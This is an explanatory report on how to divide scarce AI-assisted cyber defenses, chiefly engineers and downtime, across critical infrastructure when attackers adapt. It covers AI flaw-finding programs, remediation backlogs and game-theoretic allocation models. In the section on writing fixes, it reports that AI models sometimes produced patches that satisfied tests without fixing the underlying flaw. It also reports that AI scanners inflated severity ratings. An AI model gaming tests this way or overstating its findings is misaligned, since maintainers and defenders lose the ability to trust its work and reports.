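# Allocating Scarce AI-Enabled Defenses Across Critical Infrastructure Against Adaptive Attackers

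## What is scarce and who needs it

US law has used the term "critical infrastructure" since 2001 for systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. Examples include electric power, drinking water, hospitals and transport. Most of these systems now depend on software, which contains flaws that intruders can exploit. In the spring of 2026, AI models began to find thousands of these flaws, and the same models can help people repair them. But repairs still take skilled engineers and often a pause in service. There are too few engineers and too little acceptable downtime to protect every site at once, so someone has to decide which sites get help first.

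This differs from ordinary rationing because attackers, unlike a hazard such as rust, can find out which sites are protected and go for the others. Researchers in game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does, have worked on this kind of problem for airports, ports, transit systems and wildlife parks. Their models take a list of sites, a value for each and a limited stock of protection, and calculate how to divide the stock.

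Owners connected power grids, water systems and hospitals to digital networks because connected systems are cheaper to run, and they put off the security questions this raised, Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Engineers worry most about operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and switches. If a controller fails at a water works, the pumps can stop or the wrong dose of chlorine can go into the supply. This equipment runs for decades, and Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often cannot take it offline to repair it, so a known flaw can stay open for years.

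The sites that need help most tend to be least able to buy it. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS singled out the old control systems of municipal water works and electric utilities, along with small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, the free shared code inside most commercial products. It asked for money and technical experts for them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that would normally coordinate such help, had lost funding and staff by April 2026, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

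### From a scan to an installed fix

Hardening is any lasting improvement that makes an attack on a site less likely to succeed. A common example is installing a software fix, which can take a lot of work even for a single flaw. Suppose one manufacturer's pump controllers, used by a few hundred water utilities, have a flaw in their TCP/IP stack, the code a device uses to send and receive data on a network.

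The work starts with a scan. An engineer runs a harness, a program that maps the source code, assigns many copies of an AI model to read different parts of it, and collects the results. The scan produces a list of candidates, which are places the model has flagged as letting an attacker make the software misbehave. Some candidates come with a short program that demonstrates the attack.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The gain extends to the code inside industrial equipment. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that an AI harness helped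 researchers at the security firm Forescout find 99 flaws in ten popular TCP/IP stacks in 90 hours. The researchers estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without it.

A security specialist must then check each candidate flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's early update on its program for lending its strongest flaw-finding models to vetted organizations, describes the procedure. The specialist reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers. By May 2026, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (about 90%) as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

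Even one false alarm in ten is a burden when volunteers have to sort the reports, and the rate can be much higher. By late May Anthropic had sent more than 1,100 unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them, and in October it opened a scanning service without human review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Severity ratings need checking as well. Where both ratings were available, Claude had put 91.5% of findings in the top two severity classes, while maintainers had put 51.3% there, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. This error is a serious problem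 for anyone with few engineers, because a list on which nearly everything is urgent doesn't help them choose what to do first.

Maintainers then have to write the fix. In the spring of 2026, a serious flaw took them two weeks on average to fix, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time. A model can also draft the fix. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious flaws in real software. It counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the program's behavior. Few patches passed. Often the model closed one route and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the success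 rate is probably higher today. But a good patch must still preserve everything the program is supposed to do, and it often takes an engineer who knows the code to say what that is.

Patches for operational technology are harder to test than patches for ordinary software. Testers need to know that the attack now fails and also that the pump still starts, stops and reports its pressure as before. If a patched web browser crashes, its maker can ship another patch the next day, but a bad patch at a utility can disable its pumps. Utilities therefore want to try patches on spare equipment first, and many small utilities have none.

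Even a good fix can be delayed before it reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is about the researcher's search for what he calls backport gaps, cases in which maintainers have fixed a flaw in a program's main development copy but a released version still contains it. In the pump example, a repaired stack helps no one until the manufacturer builds new controller software with it.

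Last, each of the few hundred utilities has to install the new version during a maintenance window, a planned period when the operator can stop the equipment. At some plants such a window comes once a year or less, and a faster model does not make it come sooner. When Anthropic announced a program for infrastructure defenders in October, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) noted that it was unclear how participating companies would test and install fixes without disrupting the utilities. Anthropic itself acknowledged that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, Johnson, 2026).

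Attackers have the advantage, at least for now. They need only one working flaw, and AI can greatly speed up the search for it. Defenders have to validate, coordinate and install fixes across many teams and systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that this work is hard to speed up because rushing it can itself cause damage.

### Findings against fixes

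Remediation means verifying a discovered weakness, then writing, testing and installing the fix. The best public measure of how far it lags behind discovery is Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Poireault reports the figures below, which are for November 2, 2026.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings to date | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
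| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

The analysis is by Garrity for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the subject. Of the flaws that maintainers know about, 217 are marked as fixed and 4,866 are not, a fix rate of a little over 4%. The 217 fixes are only about 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, but that comparison is less fair because most of those findings have never reached anyone who could fix them.

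Anthropic's own dashboard shows more fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. These include the 217 and make up about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws.

The trend matters more than the level, and it also depends heavily on which count is used. Between early September and November 2, Anthropic's total of findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked fixed in its ledger rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard's broader count of fixes stood at 421 in September, and by that measure maintainers fixed about 208 flaws over the same weeks, or one for every 57 new findings. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so any short-run rate is rough.

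Some of the lag is harmless. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, and many of these reports are recent. Most flaws also never hurt anyone. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used, though a count of published flaws is weak evidence about the ones still waiting in a queue.

Some of the repairs that the ledger omits have been fast. It covers only open-source code, so it leaves out the repairs that companies like Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers.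 KIberblick's scanning project, which double-checks every finding before reporting it, has seen 80% of its 120 findings fixed.

Repair is quick when one organization finds the flaw, owns the code and can install the fix. A water utility that runs another company's controllers has to wait for the manufacturer to write the fix, then stop its pumps to install it. The ledger would not show these delays, because "fixed" there refers to the shared code, not the plants that run it.

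Anthropic complains most about verification. Over six months its models produced more than 29,000 candidates, and its reviewers got through about 6,000. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take the same reviewers almost two more years, even with no new scans. Sending the raw reports straight to maintainers shifts the backlog to them without reducing it, and Anthropic acknowledges on the sign-up page for that service, *OSS Scanner* (2026), that many projects already have more reports than they can handle.

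Access to the strongest models is also scarce, though this shortage has eased the most. In the spring of 2026, about 50 partners could use Mythos Preview, the model that started the rush, and Anthropic withheld it from everyone else because it feared misuse. By October the company had reorganized its restricted offerings into three tiers, and experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* already saw repair, rather than access, as the real bottleneck. Computing also costs money, and Anthropic did not specify who would pay for it under its infrastructure program, one of several that now distribute such tools.

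When Anthropic (2026) announced that program on October 8, it conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although its partners had found many flaws. The admission is somewhat credible because the company had strong commercial reasons to report the opposite.

Engineers have other ways to protect a site that cannot install a fix soon. They can tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login, or keep logs that reveal an intruder early. Steffenson's laboratory goes further and redesigns plants so that no computer can cause the worst failures, for instance by adding a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the controller does. All of these measures spare the defender from racing to patch each new flaw, but they need the same few people who understand the plant, and some need the same downtime.

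### Four sites and one unit of protection

A small numerical example illustrates the allocation problem. A state security office is responsible for four sites, A, B, C and D. A successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at A, 80 at B, 50 at C and 20 at D. These numbers are invented and could be in any unit, such as millions of dollars. The office has one unit of protection, which represents engineers and downtime. These are the scarce resources, since scanning all four sites is comparatively easy.

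The office may divide the unit among sites in any way. A site's share is its coverage, the probability that it is protected when an attack comes. Protection always works, an attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and a single attacker strikes a single site. All three assumptions are simplifications.

In game theory, a *player* is anyone whose choice affects the outcome. Here the players are the office and the attacker. A *payoff* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one player. For example, a successful attack on B has a payoff of −80 for the office.

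The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If A has coverage 0.25, an attack there fails one time in four and costs 100 the other three times, which makes an expected loss of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 100 = 75. In general, for a site with value *v* and coverage *c*,

expected loss = (1 − *c*) × *v*,

and the four coverages cannot add up to more than 1.

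Suppose the office splits its unit evenly.

| Site | Loss if an attack succeeds | Coverage | Expected loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.25 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 0.25 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| D | 20 | 0.25 | 15 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. For an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, the best response to the even split is to attack A, for an expected damage of 75.

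A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the unit is a single team that can be at only one site a day, the office can still produce the even split by rolling a four-sided die each morning to choose its site. An attacker who knows about the die still does not know where the team is that day.

Finally, in a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so a successful attack on C is worth +50 to the attacker and −50 to the office. Real conflicts are seldom zero-sum. When a criminal shuts down a hospital for ransom, for example, the ransom may be only a small fraction of the harm done. But the zero-sum version is the natural place to start because it needs only one number per site.

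An even split puts a quarter of the office's engineers at D, where an attack can do at most 20 in damage, while an attack on A still does 75 on average. The split may be tempting because it is easy to justify to four site managers.

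## Why adaptive attackers change the answer

The best way to improve on the even split depends on what causes the losses. Suppose lightning strikes one of the four sites, each with probability one quarter, regardless of protection. Adding 0.1 of coverage at A then saves 0.1 × 100 × ¼ = 2.5 on average, compared with 2 at B, 1.25 at C and 0.5 at D. These savings don't shrink as a site's coverage grows, so the office should keep adding to A until it is fully covered, which uses up the unit. The expected loss is then (0 + 80 + 50 + 20) ÷ 4 = 37.5, the lowest any division can achieve.

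Unlike lightning, an attacker who can see that A is fully covered will hit B and do 80 in damage. The best plan against lightning is worse against this attacker than the even split, which held the expected damage to 75.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both versions of the problem in general, assuming (as the example does) that each extra bit of protection at a site reduces the loss there by the same amount. Against chance, a defender should concentrate on the sites where protection has the most effect. Against an adversary who chooses, the defender should spread protection to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of sharing money in proportion to some measure of need matches neither solution. An even cruder rule governed the money Congress gave US states after the September 11, 2001 attacks to prepare for terrorism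 and other emergencies. More than a third was split equally and the rest was divided by population, regardless of the targets in each state, according to Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*.

### Risk as a product

Agencies that try to do better usually compute a score:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

US water utilities work with this formula. A 2018 law requires every community system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks and review the assessment at least every five years. In the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024), threat is the probability of an attack in a given period, normally a year. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss of life,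 property and service. In the four-site example, vulnerability is 1 − *c* and consequence is *v*, so the score is the expected loss calculated earlier multiplied by the probability of an attack.

According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the method was perhaps first used to forecast flooding on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and it still works well for natural hazards. Engineers can use river records to estimate how often high water comes and calculate whether a levee will hold, and raising the levee in one town doesn't cause more rain to fall on the next.

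An adaptive attacker responds to defenses, so the threat to each site depends on which sites the office protects. If the office gives each site a threat of 0.25, the scores before any protection are 25 for A, 20 for B, 12.5 for C and 5 for D, so it protects A. The attacker then turns to B, where the threat rises from 0.25 to 1 and the risk from 20 to 80. If the office updates its threat estimates and moves the whole unit to B, the attacker goes back to A and does 100 in damage. Repeating the update every year doesn't solve the problem, because each new estimate reflects the attacker's response to last year's defenses.

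The 2021 edition of EPA's guidance raised the threat term, the default yearly likelihood of a cyberattack, to 1.0 for every water system. It had been 0.3 for business computers and 0.1 for the computers that control pumps and treatment. The new value is a sensible assumption for one utility deciding how seriously to take its own security. For anyone choosing among utilities, a threat of 1.0 everywhere has no effect on the ranking, which then depends only on vulnerability and consequence. That ranking is a better starting point than one based on guessed threats, as the levelled allocation shows.

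### Can analysts estimate what an attacker will do?

Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that the score is still useful when attackers adapt. They reasoned that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that a good analyst already considers the attacker's knowledge and intentions when estimating the threat. On this view, an attack differs from an earthquake only in being harder to estimate, and expected loss is a useful first indicator for both.

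Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a series of small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, which look too hard, so only the middle one remains. In this example, the two attacks ranked most likely will not happen, whatever ranking the experts produce.

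The estimates can mislead the defender even if the attacker doesn't see them. Suppose there are two ports, East and West, and everyone agrees that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at East and 0.6 at West. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. West looks like the obvious target, so the standard analysis puts all the defenses there.

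But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the West plan would work, the attacker goes ahead when it would, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise tries East, which succeeds with probability 0.3. In that case, defending West alone saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending both ports saves 576,000. The analyst had every probability right but still chose the worse defense, because the analysis left out the attacker's research. With AI that finds software flaws, this research takes little effort, and an intruder can search a utility's software for a way in before committing to an attack.

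Historical records can mislead too. Brown and Cox invented the following ones, for two methods of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method 2 works about twice as often as method 1 for both elite and ordinary attackers. Method 1 looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only that row would spend the whole budget on stopping method 1. If elite attackers switch to method 2 in response, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%.

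Ezell objected that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot allow for what attackers know when attackers know more than they do. Both points are right, but invented cases show that the formula can fail badly without showing how often, which an agency already using it would want to know. Brown and Cox put the burden of proof on the formula's defenders, writing that nobody had shown it produces better results than random.

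The National Research Council's committee mostly agreed with the critics. It judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool for estimating risk in the terrorism domain", because a choice that changes one factor changes the others. But it kept the three terms as a way to organize the question, and credited the department's process with encouraging disciplined discussion. Having any written method also has some value. In September 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) abruptly changed how it divided a $1 billion security grant program that is supposed to follow assessed risk. Fortune (2025) reported that New York got 79% less than it expected and Illinois saw a 69% cut, while the US Virgin Islands got more than twice its expected amount. Democrats control both New York and Illinois. An association of emergency management officials said it remained unclear what method FEMA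 had used, so outsiders could not check whether the cuts reflected risk.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, proposed replacing the guessed threat with a two-level calculation. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense for which that response does the least harm.

### The levelled allocation

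Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyzed a baseline case in which the sites are independent, meaning that protecting one does not protect the others. He treated border control and intelligence, which can protect every site at once, as a separate case. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts...*, explain that in the baseline model, protecting one site lowers the expected loss there but raises it elsewhere, because the attacker becomes more likely to choose another site. The defender has to account for both effects.

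With no protection anywhere, the attacker hits A, causing a loss of 100. Protecting B, C or D first would not help, because the attacker would still choose A. So the office starts by putting 0.2 of the unit at A, which lowers the expected loss there to 80, the same as at B.

Now A and B are equally attractive, and protecting only one would leave the other's expected damage at 80, so the office has to raise coverage on both together. When A has coverage 0.5 and B has 0.375, an attack on either does 50 in damage on average, the same as an attack on C. The office has now used 0.875 of its unit. It spreads the last 0.125 over A, B and C so that expected damage falls equally at all three, to about 47.1. D gets nothing, since even an attack certain to succeed there would do only 20 in damage.

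The algebra is short. If *L* is the common expected loss, a site with value *v* needs coverage 1 − *L*/*v* to reach it. The three coverages must add up to 1:

(1 − *L*/100) + (1 − *L*/80) + (1 − *L*/50) = 1,

so *L* = 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/80 + 1/50) ≈ 47.1. The coverages are about 0.53 at A, 0.41 at B and 0.06 at C. No other division can do better. To get the attacker's best option below 47.1, the office would have to add coverage at A, B and C all at once, and it has none left to add. This is a levelled allocation: it makes the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible, here by making three sites equally attractive.

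The table compares it with the obvious alternatives. The last column assumes that an attack hits each site with probability one quarter, as the lightning does.

| Plan | Coverage at A, B, C, D | Expected loss if the attacker chooses | Expected loss if attacks fall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 37.5 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 each | 75 | 46.9 |
| Shares proportional to value | 0.40, 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 | 60 | 43.2 |
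| Levelled | 0.53, 0.41, 0.06, 0 | 47.1 | 40.3 |

Proportional shares look fair and do much better than equal ones, but they still leave A at 60 while protecting D, which no attacker seeking damage would choose. Ushakov (2006) argues more generally in *Counter-Terrorism* that protection above the common level is pointless because the attacker will use a weaker spot.

A threat of 1.0 everywhere is not such a bad input, because it can still lead to the levelled allocation. Vulnerability times consequence is (1 − *c*) × *v*, the expected loss if the attacker comes. If the office assigns each small piece of protection to the site with the highest expected loss, and recalculates after every piece, it arrives at the levelled allocation. An agency could therefore keep most of its existing scoring work, but it would have to drop the guessed threat and stop treating the ranking as fixed. FEMA had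 moved slightly in this direction by 2010, when it cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10, although its reason was that today's threat estimates do little to predict future attacks.

Ushakov's model can also be used to calculate the budget needed to keep losses to a tolerable level. To hold the worst expected loss in the example to 30, the office needs 0.7 units at A, 0.625 at B and 0.4 at C, or 1.725 in all. To hold it to 20, the value of D, the office needs 2.15. A state legislature might find these figures more useful than a ranking, since they show how much extra engineers would reduce the loss.

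Protection seldom comes in such smooth amounts. In Ushakov's example, which uses invented costs, a stadium faces suicide bombers, a truck bomb and a small plane. Giving every measure at least a 0.95 chance of stopping its kind of attack costs 99 units, including 75 for an armed helicopter. Roadblocks have no 0.95 version, so the planner has to pay for the next one up, at 0.99. Maintenance windows limit remediation in a similar way, because a utility either installs the fix in this year's window or waits for the next. When the protection is a single team, a daily random draw like the earlier die roll can still give the levelled coverage.

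The example also assumes that the attacker values the sites as the office does. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) drops that assumption for a defender who allocates protection before the attacker chooses. The defender should still level, but should level what the attacker stands to gain. In both cases, protection must make a site less attractive to the attacker. Mathews and Lowenberg point out that some terrorists might want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site, so more guards could draw an attack.

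### Do attackers really move?

The case for levelling depends on deflection, the shift of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones. The best-known evidence comes from terrorism. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and researchers later had years of data from before and after that date.

Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) used an interrupted time series, which compares the pattern of attacks before and after a policy starts. They studied four measures taken between 1973 and 1986: metal detectors, extra security for US embassies and their staff, the Reagan administration's "get-tough" laws on terrorism, and the 1986 air strike on Libya. The metal detectors were the most successful, but that result alone doesn't show whether the hijackers gave up or did something else.

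Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined that question using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined the before-and-after comparison with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each kind of attack from the recent past of all the kinds together, so it can detect a fall in one kind that comes with a rise in another. After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages rose. Stronger embassies had a similar result. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that attacks on the buildings declined while assassinations of officials and soldiers outside the protected compounds increased. Later work by Brandt and Sandler, which Mathews and Lowenberg cite,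 found that as governments and armies protected themselves better, terrorists increasingly targeted businesses and private individuals.

These results call for caution because the studies had only 84 observations (21 years of quarterly data) and no comparison case without metal detectors. Other things also changed at about the same time, such as the February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, which closed off a popular destination. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings, but displacement to other attacks is only a possibility.

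The results also don't show that attacks move one for one, as they do in the model. Enders and Sandler found complements as well as substitutes. Some kinds of attack fall together, so a defense against one can also reduce others. Kidnappers of the 1970s are also an imperfect guide to people who break into water utilities. An intruder who finds one utility's controllers patched can try the next from the same desk, which suggests that intruders can switch targets more easily than kidnappers could, but this is only an inference.

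The office doesn't need to know exactly how many attackers adapt. Powell's 2007 framework includes threats that are partly strategic and partly not, and the example can be treated the same way. Suppose a share of attacks comes from an adaptive attacker and the rest fall at random, a quarter on each site. If the adaptive share is below about 6%, the office should put everything on A. Between about 6% and 24%, the best plan is to put 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B, which limits the worst expected loss to 50. Above 24%, the levelled allocation is best. These thresholds depend on the example's invented values. They are low because levelling, compared with putting everything on A, adds only 2.8 to the expected loss if attacks are random but cuts it by 32.9 if the attacker chooses the target.

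## Committing to a random defense

The levelled allocation gives 0.53 of the office's unit to A, 0.41 to B and 0.06 to C. The office could divide money that way, but not a team of specialists who search networks for intruders, because the team can't be at several sites at once. Suppose the team can watch one site a day and always stops an attack there.

The exact shares are 9/17, 7/17 and 1/17, so a manager could follow them with a fixed rota that puts the team at A for nine of every 17 days, at B for seven and at C for one. An attacker who learns the rota knows where the team will be each day. On the nine days when the team is at A, the attacker can hit B and do damage of 80. On the other eight days, the attacker can hit A and do damage of 100. The average is about 89, and an attacker who can wait for a day when A is undefended does 100 every time.

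If the office instead draws the site at random each morning, with 9, 7 and 1 chances in 17, the team spends about as many days at each site as before. Even an attacker who knows these odds can expect to do at most 47.1 in damage at any site on any day, provided they cannot tell where the team is that day. The odds also matter, because choosing the site with a four-sided die would be just as unpredictable but would leave an expected loss of 75 at A.

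Rotation suits protection that people supply day by day, such as monitoring, inspection and patrols. An installed software fix can't move to another site the next day, so lasting improvements need a different model. The draw also has to stay secret until the attack, because seeing where the team went that morning helps an attacker as much as knowing the schedule.

### The model in full

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan, and a follower sees the plan before choosing. Economists first used such games to study competition between two firms. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads and the attacker follows. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gave the security version a compact form that later work has largely kept.

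The game has a list of targets, of which the attacker strikes one. The defender has *m* resources, such as teams or patrols, and each can cover one target at a time. Every target *t* comes with four payoffs:

- *U*cov(*t*) and *U*unc(*t*), what the defender gets from an attack on *t* when it is covered and when it is uncovered;
- *V*cov(*t*) and *V*unc(*t*), what the attacker gets in the same two cases.

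Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so *U*cov is higher than *U*unc and *V*cov is lower than *V*unc. The two sides' payoffs need not be opposites, and protecting targets that the attacker leaves alone affects neither side.

The defender commits to a coverage vector, which is a list of probabilities *c*(*t*), one per target. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most *m*. If the attacker then strikes *t*, the expected payoffs are

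defender: *U*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) × *U*cov(*t*) + (1 − *c*(*t*)) × *U*unc(*t*)

attacker: *V*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) × *V*cov(*t*) + (1 − *c*(*t*)) × *V*unc(*t*)

The targets with the highest *V*(*t*) make up the *attack set*. The office's four sites are a special case in which an attack on a covered site is worth 0 to both sides, and an attack on an uncovered site is worth −*v* to the office and +*v* to the attacker. With the levelled coverage, the attack set is A, B and C.

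A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a coverage vector, together with a rule for how the attacker responds to every possible coverage vector, that meets three conditions:

1. Whatever the coverage, the attacker strikes a target in the attack set.
2. If the attack set contains several targets, the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender.
3. Given that rule, no other coverage vector would leave the defender better off.

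Condition 2 looks odd because we wouldn't expect attackers to help the defender. Depending on the game, it can make no difference or determine almost the entire outcome.

*Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, gives an example in which the two sides' interests differ. Two teams defend four targets, and an attacker who runs into a team loses something.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
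|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | −10 | −2 |

### Computing the best coverage

*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) sets out, for this game, a method that works for any Stackelberg game. For each target, the defender considers only the plans that make that target a best response for the attacker, and finds the one that is best for the defender. The defender then chooses the best of these plans. Each target's search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

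If the program has to list every way of assigning 10 teams to 100 targets, it must handle about 17 trillion assignments. The compact model needs only 100 coverage probabilities and 400 payoffs, because it doesn't matter which team covers a target.

Kiekintveld and colleagues went further with an algorithm called ORIGAMI, which needs no linear program at all. It does for general payoffs what the levelling procedure did for the four sites. To push the attacker's expected payoff at a target down to some level *x*, the defender needs coverage

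(*V*unc − *x*) ÷ (*V*unc − *V*cov).

ORIGAMI sorts the targets by what the attacker would get from each if it were uncovered. It starts with the most attractive, and takes in the next one each time added coverage brings the attacker's best payoff down to that target's level. In the two-team example it goes like this:

| Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of 4 | Coverage of 3 | Coverage of 2 | Coverage of 1 | Teams used |
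|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Target 1 gets more coverage than target 2, although both sides care less about it. An attacker caught at target 2 loses 4, so a one-in-three chance of meeting a team is enough to deter an attack. An attacker caught at target 1 loses only 1, so the chance must be one in two to cancel the gain.

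The procedure stops for one of two reasons. The teams may run out, in which case ORIGAMI spreads whatever is left over the targets already in the set, in proportions that keep them equally attractive. Or some target may reach full coverage. The attacker can always collect the covered payoff there, so pushing the other targets below that level would achieve nothing. (Anyone copying the published pseudocode should know that it has the comparison for the first of these tests reversed.)

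The result is optimal for three reasons. Coverage outside the attack set is wasted, because the attacker would not strike there anyway. Given condition 2, adding a target to the attack set can't hurt the defender, so the set should be as large as possible. Once the teams are fully used, the defender can raise coverage at one target in the set only by taking it from another, which the attacker then strictly prefers.

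Kiekintveld and colleagues also wrote a more general program, ERASER, for games where coverage doesn't always help the defender and hurt the attacker. On random games with 20 targets and five teams, the fastest earlier method took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, specify a security game in about twenty lines of Python. Their solver's coverage cut the expected loss by about 80% compared with equal coverage, but this was on a single randomly generated game, and the solver breaks ties in the defender's favor. In the four-site example, levelling cuts the loss by 37% compared with an equal split.

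A defender can also improve a plan by adjusting coverage a little at a time. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), in security games without coincidences among the payoffs, a plan that no small change can improve is as good as the best plan overall. In these games, gradual adjustment therefore won't leave the defender stuck with a poor plan.

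Coverage probabilities still have to become a daily roster. With one team this is a single random draw. With two, separate draws would sometimes send both teams to the same target and waste one of them, so the office should draw a pair. In the example, a six-sided die does the job:

| Roll | Teams go to |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | targets 1 and 3 |
| 3 | targets 1 and 4 |
| 4 or 5 | targets 2 and 4 |
| 6 | targets 3 and 4 |

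Target 4 comes up on four of the six faces, targets 1 and 3 on three each, and target 2 on two, as the coverage requires. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use a theorem from 1946 to show that such a roster always exists when each team covers one target at a time, and that a computer can find it quickly. This holds even if some teams can cover only certain targets.

### When one trip covers several targets

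An inspector who visits a remote water works may also visit the one in the next town on the same trip. An air marshal who flies out on one plane has to fly back on another. Researchers call a set of targets that one resource covers together a *schedule*, and schedules rule out some coverage vectors. Suppose one inspector can visit either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. The office can't give targets 1 and 3 coverage of 0.5 each without also covering target 2 every day.

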